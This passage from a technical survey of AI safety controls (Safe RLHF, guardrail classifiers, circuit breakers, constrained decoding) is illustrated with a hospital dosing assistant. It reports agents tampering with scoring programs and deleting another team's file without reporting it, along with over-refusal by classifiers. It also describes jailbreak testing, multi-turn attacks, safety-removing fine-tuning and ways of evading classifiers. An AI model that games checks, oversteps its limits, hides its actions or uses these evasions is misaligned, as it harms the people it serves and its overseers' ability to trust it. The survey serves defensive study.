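DPO fits the model directly to the human choices, much as in supervised fine-tuning, without generating new responses, so it needs less computing power and trains more stably than RLHF. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys suggesting that RLHF does better on complex content and on prompts unlike the training data. The second advantage matters for a hospital, because patients will ask things that no annotator thought of.

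### A separate price for harm

A single reward has to cover everything people like about an answer, so a clear, complete answer that allows 1,000 mg may score higher than a vague one that tells the patient to ask her doctor. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each one as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

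Dai and colleagues used these data to train a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. The cost model learns from the safety labels as well as the rankings, so zero on its scale separates harmful responses (positive cost) from safe ones (negative cost). It classified between 85% and 96% of test responses correctly, depending on the round of training.

The aim was to maximise helpfulness while keeping c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee something about every response a model might produce, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

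maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ τ

J_R is the average reward, J_C is the average cost, and τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. (The drift penalty still applies, and can be counted as part of J_R.) To solve this, they used a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ ( J_C(θ) − τ )

To see why this works, fix the model and choose the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the model meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the best choice is λ = 0 and L equals J_R. If the model breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ pushes L down without end. A developer who maximises this smallest value over θ therefore has to pick a model that meets the limit and, among those, the most helpful one. In practice, the software alternates between two updates. It changes the weights to raise the average of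 r − λc, and then it changes λ, in the simplest version by

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (J_C − τ) )

where η is a small step size. λ acts as a price on harm that rises while the model is over the limit and falls once it is under.

The weight on the penalty for harmful responses can also be fixed in advance instead of adjusted during training. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The low ones gave up too much harmlessness, the high ones gave up too much helpfulness, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

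They then ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training. On their evaluation prompts, many of which testers had written to provoke harmful answers, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by an Elo margin equivalent to winning about nine comparisons in ten. Current commercial models start from a much better position than Alpaca-7B did in 2023, so they are unlikely to gain as much. The experiments covered only single-turn conversations, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its own safeguards weaken in long ones.

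### Why an average limit allows violations

Because J_C is an average, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second response is harmful. In the same way, an assistant's very polite responses to a thousand patients could offset a few wrong doses, since the cost model scores everything on one scale.

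Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. More training under the average limit made it no safer, because the algorithm had no violation to correct and could optimize for helpfulness instead.

They replace c with max(c, 0) before averaging, so that a safe response counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, the average becomes 2.5, and the model fails. The new average can be zero only if the model never produces a response with a positive cost, which is the condition Dai and colleagues wanted. Training with this new average reduced the number of unsafe responses, but Peng and colleagues concede that finding a model that fully meets the condition is extremely hard and may be impossible. The cost model also misjudges some responses, so even a model that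 met the condition could produce unsafe ones.

### Testing the trained model

Safe RLHF has another gap. The limit is something that training aims at, and no step checks that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add that check. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some of the prompts before training. It trains the model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below τ. It then runs the trained model on the m prompts it set aside and computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

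U = (mean cost) + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on δ, the tolerated chance of error. If U is at or below τ, the algorithm releases the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep the old model. The algorithm can release a model that breaks the limit only if the true average lies above U, and U is built so that this happens with probability at most δ.

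Suppose, as an invented example, that τ = 0, δ = 0.1, and the costs have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4. With 100 test prompts, U is about 0.02 and the model fails, but with 4,000, U is about −0.42 and the same model passes. If the costs are normally distributed, about 45% of that model's responses have a cost above zero, which counts as harmful under the cost model, even though the certificate is valid.

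The models that Chittepu and colleagues trained did far better than this, with the cost model rating between 97% and 99% of their responses as safe. In 30 repetitions with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the limit. By the rule of three, 30 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 10%, so the result supports the promised rate but not a stricter one. In a separate test with five thresholds and one trial each, ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, while HC-RLHF met all five. In GPT-4's comparison of the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts, HC-RLHF won more often on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the added caution did not obviously make these small models less useful.

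The guarantee also assumes that patients' prompts after release resemble those in the test, and that the average cost is roughly normally distributed. The second assumption is less reliable when severe failures are rare. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing among 4,000 test prompts, in which case it affects neither the mean nor the standard deviation.

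A later method tries to control these rare cases by limiting the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) requires that, for any given cost, the trained model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed it. Good answers can then no longer offset terrible ones. But the standard is relative, so if the reference model gives a lethal dose once in 10,000 answers, the trained model may do so too.

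### Training on written policies

All these methods learn what counts as harm from examples that people have labelled. A developer can also write the policy down and train a model on the text. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates and revises responses according to a list of principles, so training needs far fewer human labels.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, applies the idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy and writes reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the poor examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model must learn to reproduce the relevant rules in its reasoning. Finally, during reinforcement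 learning, a grader with access to the policy scores the answers. OpenAI reported that models trained this way resisted more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests. However, the reasoning takes time, and when the policy changes, the weights still contain the old version.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, grades the model's answer. Earlier safety training mostly taught models to comply or refuse based on the user's request. The new reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, and a response can earn helpfulness by offering a safe alternative. Suppose the liver patient asks whether she can double her dose because the pain is bad. Answering yes might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Stating her 500 mg cap, explaining why her liver makes it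 necessary and telling her whom to call tonight might get 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Probably the best argument for training as a method of control is that it can teach a model to write a good answer, while a filter can only withhold a bad one. Banerjee and colleagues make a similar point about people in distress, for whom a refusal can amount to abandonment. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than its refusal-trained predecessor o3, particularly on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. However, multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores to set the reward can still favor the wrong answer. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, more than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.4.

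### Retraining the hidden states

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, train the model's hidden states instead of its answers. The developer needs one set of harmful texts and one of ordinary texts. For each harmful text, the training software compares the hidden state h_new of the model in training with the state h_old of the unmodified model, and minimises

max( 0, cos(h_new, h_old) )

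The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training therefore turns the hidden states for harmful text away from the directions that the later layers can use. For ordinary text, training minimises the distance ‖h_new − h_old‖ so the model keeps working as before. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its states should move into the altered region and the text should break down.

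A circuit breaker acts on what the model is about to write, so it does not need to recognise every way of phrasing a request. It greatly reduced attack success rates in the original tests. Later in 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues showed that human testers using several turns still often got past defences of this kind, which had looked strong against automated, single-message attacks. A patient whose question triggers the circuit breaker may also get gibberish, so a hospital would still need another component to replace it with a usable reply.

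Banerjee and colleagues edit the weights with simple arithmetic. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers, subtract the original weights from the copy's, and keep only the largest differences, which they treat as a "harm vector" H′. The edited model has the weights

θ′ = θ − λH′

where λ here sets the strength of the edit. Nobody has to write any safe answers, but the developer does have to build a harmful model and keep it secure. ProSocialAlign combines this edit with a scorer that guides decoding.

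### What training costs

After training, control through the weights influences every token of every response. It requires no separate check and adds no delay, unless the model writes out its reasoning first. Most of the drawbacks arise before or after the model generates a response.

Dai and colleagues describe the financial cost of preference training as substantial, even for a model with seven billion parameters. The standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, uses at least four models at once: the model in training, the starting model, the reward model and a "critic" that estimates future reward. Safe RLHF adds a cost model. A hospital that uses preference training to teach its assistant a dosing rule will have to pay for more training when the rule changes.

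Training can also make a model less capable. Ji and colleagues describe a study in which filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data made harmful output less likely but lowered scores on standard benchmarks. In RLHF, the drift penalty limits this kind of loss, and developers often mix in some supervised fine-tuning for the same reason. Over-refusal is another possible side effect. The Safe RLHF experiments with fixed penalties for harm show how it happens. When the penalty is too large, the safest policy is to say very little. The *HealMed* results suggest that over-refusal is now a minor problem on ordinary medical questions.

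Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, even when the new data is harmless. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat on ordinary, harmless instruction data, and both models then complied with more harmful requests. One likely reason is that safety training often changes little more than the opening of a response. Banerjee and colleagues cite research showing that refusals often depend on the first few output tokens. Fine-tuning a model to begin every answer helpfully could therefore unintentionally remove much of its protection. A hospital that fine-tunes a safe model on its own discharge letters, even if only to improve their style, can no longer rely on the provider's safety tests.

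### How far current models differ

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much the behaviour of current models varies. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

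*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates for 20 models, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap of 62 percentage points between the lowest and highest rates.

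Differences in training probably explain much of the gap, but the benchmark cannot show which training method worked, because the finished models it compares also differ in size, data and other ways. Reinforcement learning may even be part of the problem. If the program that scores a model's work during training has a flaw, training rewards the model for exploiting it. Faisal reports an August 2026 finding by Anthropic that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

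A good result on this benchmark does not carry over to others. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden hostile instructions. A hospital therefore has to test for the behaviour it needs rather than rely on a model's general reputation for safety. Even 0.8% is one run in 125, which is too many for an agent that can delete other teams' files.

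## Classifiers that check what goes in and what comes out

If a model still fails too often after training, a developer can add a guardrail classifier, a separate model or probe that judges prompts or responses and can block them. Most of these classifiers read only text, so a hospital can use one with a model it rents.

### From a written policy to a blocked answer

A guardrail starts with a policy. A hospital's policy might allow its assistant to explain what a drug does and repeat the dose in the patient's record, but not to suggest a higher dose. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call such a policy a constitution. Theirs covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists permitted topics, such as common medications and high-school chemistry, as well as restricted ones, because a classifier that learns only what to block will block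 too much.

The developer then needs labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write questions on every topic in the constitution, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, had a model generate new attacks in known styles, and added harmless material from contractors.

A classifier trained on such examples gives each text a score, and the software flags any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, such as at most half a percentage point more refusals on a public collection of multi-turn chats. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

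Once a classifier flags text, the software has to act on the flag. It can block the text, have the model rewrite it, pass the request to a weaker model or send it to a person. This choice affects how much harm a false alarm does, since a patient who waits ten minutes for a nurse is better off than one who gets a blank screen. The action can also fail even when the classifier works. In one of Anthropic's tests, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, which at first looked like a successful attack on the classifier.

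### What the classifier reads

The simplest guardrail is a list of forbidden words or patterns. It runs almost instantly and anyone can inspect it, but it misses paraphrases, such as "a gram" for "1000 mg".

A language model can judge meaning instead. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is an early example. Its prompt contains a list of harm categories and the conversation, and it answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category. The developer can turn this answer into a score by comparing the values z that the model assigns to the two words before sampling:

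p(unsafe) = σ( z_unsafe − z_safe )

According to *TRACE* (2026), the first Llama Guard had seven billion parameters and 13,997 training examples. Llama Guard 4 (2025) has 12 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard (2025) comes in sizes down to 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 1.19 million examples. YuFeng-XGuard (2026) was trained on 2.8 million examples and gives reasons for its verdicts. Writing out reasons takes time, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that reasoning helped in judging prompts, where intent can be subtle, but not responses, which usually state the harm openly.

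Specialised training may matter less than these numbers suggest. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of guardrails on text, images, audio and video, two of the three best performers were general-purpose models. A detection score also means little on its own. In the same test, a small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, scored 80.3 on safety, but it flagged a large share of the harmless queries and had the worst utility score, 34.5.

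A more basic weakness of a general classifier is that it may barely use the liver patient's record. "You can take up to 1000 mg" is harmless for most adults, so the classifier can recognize the danger to her only by using that record. When *MedGuardBench* (2026) removed patient profiles from the input, the accuracy of general models, guardrails and medical models hardly changed, so they had barely been using the profiles. Training with profiles raised accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points over the same training without them, and sharply reduced false alarms.

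Some classifiers take the policy as input, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. *LPG* (2026) tested whether they follow it. The paper took conversations that each broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained for this task, changed its verdict only 36% of the time. It was the most accurate of the three with the full policy, at 81.65%, but reordering the rules cut that to 74.23%. It had probably learned what policies usually forbid. A hospital that deletes a rule should test whether the classifier has stopped enforcing it.

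Long policies also slow the check down. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) arrange the rules in an editable tree. Their classifier finds the branch that applies, then judges the case under those rules only. When they used it to approve AI agents' actions, mean review time per task fell from 4.80 seconds with a fine-tuned language-model judge to 1.33 seconds, and they observed no policy violations with either.

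Probes on the generating model's own hidden states need less computation than any other classifiers that can judge meaning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fit a single probe to the hidden states of all the layers. The model already computes these states to generate text, so the probe adds only one weighted sum per token. They estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion, some 20,000 times as many.

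Training such a probe is hard because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful response and a harmless one may both begin "Here are the steps", and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on those words. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. They also weight each position's error by the exponential of its averaged score, so positions that look harmless count for little. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract weapons information, the attack success rate with the best probe was about 1.4%, close to that of a separate classifier that needs much more computation. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A hospital that rents its model also cannot build such a probe.

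### Checking during or after writing

A classifier can read the finished response or check it piece by piece. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the total delay when the model writes N tokens at v tokens per second, in M chunks of about a sentence each, and each check takes D seconds.

| When the check runs | Total time |
|---|---|
| Once, on the finished response | N/v + D |
| After each chunk, while the model waits | N/v + M·D |
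| After each chunk, while the model writes the next | N/v + (M − 1)·Δ + D |

Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next chunk, max(0, D − N/(M·v)). In *SentGuard*'s tests, the average response had 160 tokens (N) in 16 chunks (M), and a check took 36 milliseconds (D). At 50 tokens a second (v), writing takes 3.2 seconds. The total is about 3.24 seconds with a single check at the end, 3.78 if the model pauses for a check after each chunk, and 3.24 if the checks run in parallel with the writing. Parallel checking also lets the patient start reading after about a quarter of a second, rather than waiting for the whole response. The checks delay the text only if the model writes faster than about 280 tokens a second.

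Checking every token leaves less time for each check. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports generation times of 9.8 milliseconds per token for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 99.2 milliseconds for the 70-billion-parameter version. A 36-millisecond check could keep up with the larger model but not the smaller one.

A streaming classifier has to judge unfinished text, which is harder than judging a complete response, and it can't undo a wrong stop. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 responses. Two classifiers trained on token-level labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, often stopped the text before that token, perhaps because they reacted to alarming words. Sharma and colleagues train their streaming classifier so that, by the end of training, it judges a response by the highest score so far, because a single score above the threshold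 is enough to stop the response.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. In general, if π is the share of harmful conversations, s the share of them that the filter catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags,

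share of alarms that are right = πs / ( πs + (1 − π)f )

Because harmful text is so rare (π is small), the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate f. Even a filter that caught all harmful text (s = 1) would be right in only about 9% of its alarms at the same f.

A second check on the flagged conversations, using more compute, helps a great deal, for example when it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent of the first's.

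| System | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Both checks, independent errors | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| Both checks, the second upholding 20% of false alarms | 903 | 1,998 | 31% |
| A looser first check (99% caught, 5% wrongly flagged), then an independent second | 941 | 500 | 65% |

The second check reads only 10,940 conversations, about 1.1% of the total. Even if it costs twenty times as much per conversation as the first, it adds only about a fifth to the total cost. If a person then reviews the remaining alarms at two minutes each, the second check cuts review time from 365 hours to 33.

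But the second check also clears some conversations that the first rightly flagged, so the number of missed harmful conversations rises from 50 to about 97. Setting the first check to flag more conversations brings this down to about 60. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a harmless question that confuses one classifier, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses, tends to confuse another. The third row of the table is probably more accurate for two similar classifiers.

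### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of such systems. In its 2025 design, one classifier read the prompt and another read the response as the model wrote it. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody submitted one that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

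That prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more permissive version and ran automated tests on it, using attacks absent from its training. The attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Because the 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, they provide little evidence about the deployable version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

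The system's main weakness was that it judged prompts and responses separately, so it could miss harm that is recognisable only to someone who reads both. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads the response in the light of the prompt. This made the system about 50% more expensive, so they put a smaller classifier in front and sent only the exchanges it flagged, about 10%, to the larger one. In the final version a probe does the first screening. For the exchanges it escalates, the software combines both scores:

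z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Combining the probe and the classifier works well because their errors tend to overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. In a month of real traffic, during which the system only recorded its results, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of them. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

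| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious vulnerability here if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

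The cost saving is the best supported of these results. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% in the first row of the table.

The gain in robustness is plausible but uncertain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The results also depend on testing effort. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one for the final system when Anthropic published its results.

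### Checking a drug-safety report against its source

Weapons classifiers have to judge meaning, but part of the job is simpler in drug-safety reporting because the software can compare the generated text with a source. Drug companies collect reports of suspected side effects from many countries, and someone has to translate them before safety staff can assess them. Hakim, Painter and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model, mt5-xl, on reports from the drug company GSK and used it to turn Japanese reports into English narratives. Their 2024 preprint, *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, later published in *Scientific Reports*, describes three guardrails.

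The first screens incoming documents. It averages the model's vectors for all the tokens in a document and measures the distance from that average to the nearest genuine reports in the training data. A large distance suggests that the document is the wrong kind. Hakim and colleagues tested it on 25 unsuitable documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. Its AUROC was 0.80, which means that a random unsuitable document had a larger distance than a random genuine report about 80% of the time.

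The second guardrail targets what medicine calls a "never event", an error that a sound system should make impossible. Here the event is a drug in the translation that the source never mentions. The software

1. searches both texts for drug names, using GSK's own drug dictionary,
2. matches brand names with generic ones,
3. lists every drug that appears in one text but not the other, and
4. takes the report out of normal processing if the list is not empty, for automatic correction or for a person to check.

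It does the same for side effects, using a standard medical dictionary. The comparison works in both directions, so it can catch omitted drugs as well as invented ones.

Safety experts had reviewed 210 of the translations. In a random sample of 20, the guardrail caught every drug name that the experts had marked as invented. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even 20 catches out of 20 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 14%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

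The name check also covers only a small part of the errors. The experts found a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in 127 of the 210 translations, a wrong dose in 34, and a wrong or missing side effect or outcome in 149. They judged only 73 clinically accurate, though today's models translate far better than mt5-xl. A translation can pass the name check if it names the right drug but gives ten times the dose, or if it spells a drug correctly in one place and wrongly in another. The check on side effects raised many false alarms even on human translations, perhaps because people describe symptoms in ordinary words that a dictionary doesn't list.

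The third guardrail highlights words about which the model was uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy H is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. A reviewer could read the highlighted words first. But the more accurate translations had higher average entropy, so the model seems to have been more confident when it was wrong, and a reviewer who trusted the highlighting could easily skip the worst errors. Of the three guardrails, the dictionary comparison looks the most useful because it doesn't rely on the model to detect its own mistakes.

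An online pharmacy used the same idea for the directions on its labels. Its system, described in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, compares what the model extracts from a prescription with the medication catalogue. If the model extracts "apply" for a tablet whose catalogue entry has "take", the system offers no suggestion. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* describes such narrow tasks, in which software can check the output against structured data, as more practical in the near term than fully autonomous judgments about drug safety.

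### Where classifiers fail

Classifiers are least reliable on text unlike their training data, and a change of language alone can make them less reliable. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a test of guardrails for refugees' and asylum seekers' questions, in which identical policies in English and Farsi led to different scores. The classifiers also often approved claims they could not verify, such as that an aid organisation exists. Giving the checker a web search helped in some cases, and in one case it exposed a factual error that the checker without search had passed. But 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, and one of the models rarely used the search.

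Harm can also build up over several messages, none of which looks alarming alone. Checking the whole conversation helps. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Anthropic's checks now cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. The drawback is that material the user never typed can trigger a block. Someone who spreads a project over several accounts can still escape a classifier that checks one conversation at a time.

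A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it, however well it scores on tests. Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were not running on 133 million chats with contractors.

The deeper limit is that a classifier can reject a bad answer but cannot write a good one. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, give this as a reason to change the hidden states during generation instead of only reading them. The obvious remedy is to have the model try again until an answer passes. Suppose the assistant gives the liver patient the wrong dose 20% of the time, and the filter catches 95% of wrong answers and rejects 1% of right ones. Among the answers that pass, the share with the wrong dose is

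(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 1.2%

That is a large improvement, and it takes an average of 1.25 attempts. But if the model gives the wrong dose 99% of the time, the software needs about 17 attempts on average, and 83% of the answers that pass are still wrong. The filter can only choose among the answers the model writes. A scorer that helps choose each token can act before the model finishes a bad answer.

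### What a separate checker makes easier

A hospital can test a classifier without waiting for the model to fail. If a dose checker catches all 300 wrong answers in a test, it probably misses fewer than one in 100, by the rule of three. Software can produce those wrong answers in minutes by changing the numbers in correct ones. If the model independently errs once in 100 answers, the two results together support an error rate of one in 10,000. Testing the whole assistant would take 30,000 error-free trials to support the same rate. However, the test proves little unless the invented errors resemble the model's real ones.

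Developers can also revise a classifier without changing the model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task over harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic deliberately kept a margin, so the classifier still blocks some questions that are very probably harmless.

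Checking a text against its source can also leave a clearer audit record than scoring it. Hakim and colleagues built a screen that shows the Japanese and English texts with every unmatched drug name in red, so a reviewer can see why the software stopped the report and correct the name.

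## Decoding under exact rules

Before sampling each token, constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break a stated rule. Filtering finished answers instead may take many attempts to produce a good one. Constrained decoding needs no labelled examples or training, but the developer has to state the rule exactly.

Suppose a warehouse robot accepts only the command STOP, or MOVE followed by a speed from 0 to 5. A developer can write this as a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings:

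STOP|MOVE [0-5]

The vertical bar means "or", and the brackets allow any one digit from 0 to 5. The software converts the expression into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads text. The current state determines what may come next.

| State | Text so far | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | STOP, MOVE |
| Speed needed | MOVE | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
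| Complete | STOP, or MOVE and a speed | End of output |

(For simplicity, each word is one token here, and so is each digit with the space before it.)

At each step the software sets the probability of every illegal token to zero, which is called masking, and divides the others by their sum Z:

p′(x) = p(x) / Z for legal tokens, and 0 for all others

Suppose after MOVE the unmodified model gives "8" a probability of 0.80, "slowly" 0.10, "2" 0.06 and "5" 0.04. The probabilities of the legal tokens, "2" and "5", add up to Z = 0.10, and dividing by Z raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. The robot can't receive "MOVE 8", but the software is choosing between two speeds to which the model gave low probabilities, and nothing in the output shows this. A developer could record Z and stop the robot whenever Z is very low.

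### From characters to tokens

Rules describe characters, but models write tokens, and *SGLang* (2023) notes that the two do not correspond one to one. The software must block the token " 30" even though it begins like a legal speed. It should also allow the model to write STOP as "ST" followed by "OP". The software therefore has to run the automaton through every character of a token.

Some tokens span two parts of the grammar. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, give an example from Python. If the text so far is "def f", the token "oo(" finishes the function name "foo" and opens its parameter list.

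Checking a whole vocabulary this way at every step is slow. Willard and Louf's library, Outlines, lists in advance the tokens that the automaton can read from each state. During generation, Outlines only looks up the current state, which on average takes the same time regardless of vocabulary size.

Such a list is possible because a regular expression has finitely many states. JSON, a common data format, and most programming languages allow brackets to be nested to any depth, so they need a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves and one another. The machine that matches such a grammar, a pushdown automaton, keeps a stack of unfinished rules. The stack can grow without limit, so no program can list the legal tokens for every possible stack.

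In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that the top of the stack is enough to judge nearly all tokens. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens had to be checked against the full stack. Working out in advance what can follow each rule cut that to 120. XGrammar also does its checks while the graphics processor runs the model. Dong and colleagues report that it handles grammars up to 100 times faster per token than earlier tools.

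### Dead ends

A text can obey every rule so far and still have no legal ending, so the software has to check whether one exists. For a finite automaton this is easy, because a program can find every state from which no path leads to a complete output and block the tokens that lead there. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls such states dead.

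The type rules of a programming language, such as the rule that a function expecting text cannot take a number, are much harder to enforce. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) enforced such rules for TypeScript. In one of their examples, the program so far ends in "parseInt(num", where parseInt needs text and num is a number. An ordinary compiler cannot be used here because it checks only finished programs. Their software searches for operations that would turn the number into text. It finds ".toString()", so it lets the model continue that way and blocks continuations that would leave a number in place.

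On two sets of programming problems, type rules cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 74.8% and 56.0%. Perfect syntax alone would have cut it by 9.0% and 4.8%, since only 6% of the compilation errors in the experiments were syntax errors. But the share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

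Testing every token against the type rules was so slow that every problem ran past a five-minute limit. Mündler and colleagues instead sample a token, test it, and sample again only if it is illegal. This gives the same probabilities as masking all illegal tokens, and the first sampled token was legal 99.4% of the time. The median time per program still rose by 39% on one set of problems and 52% on the other.

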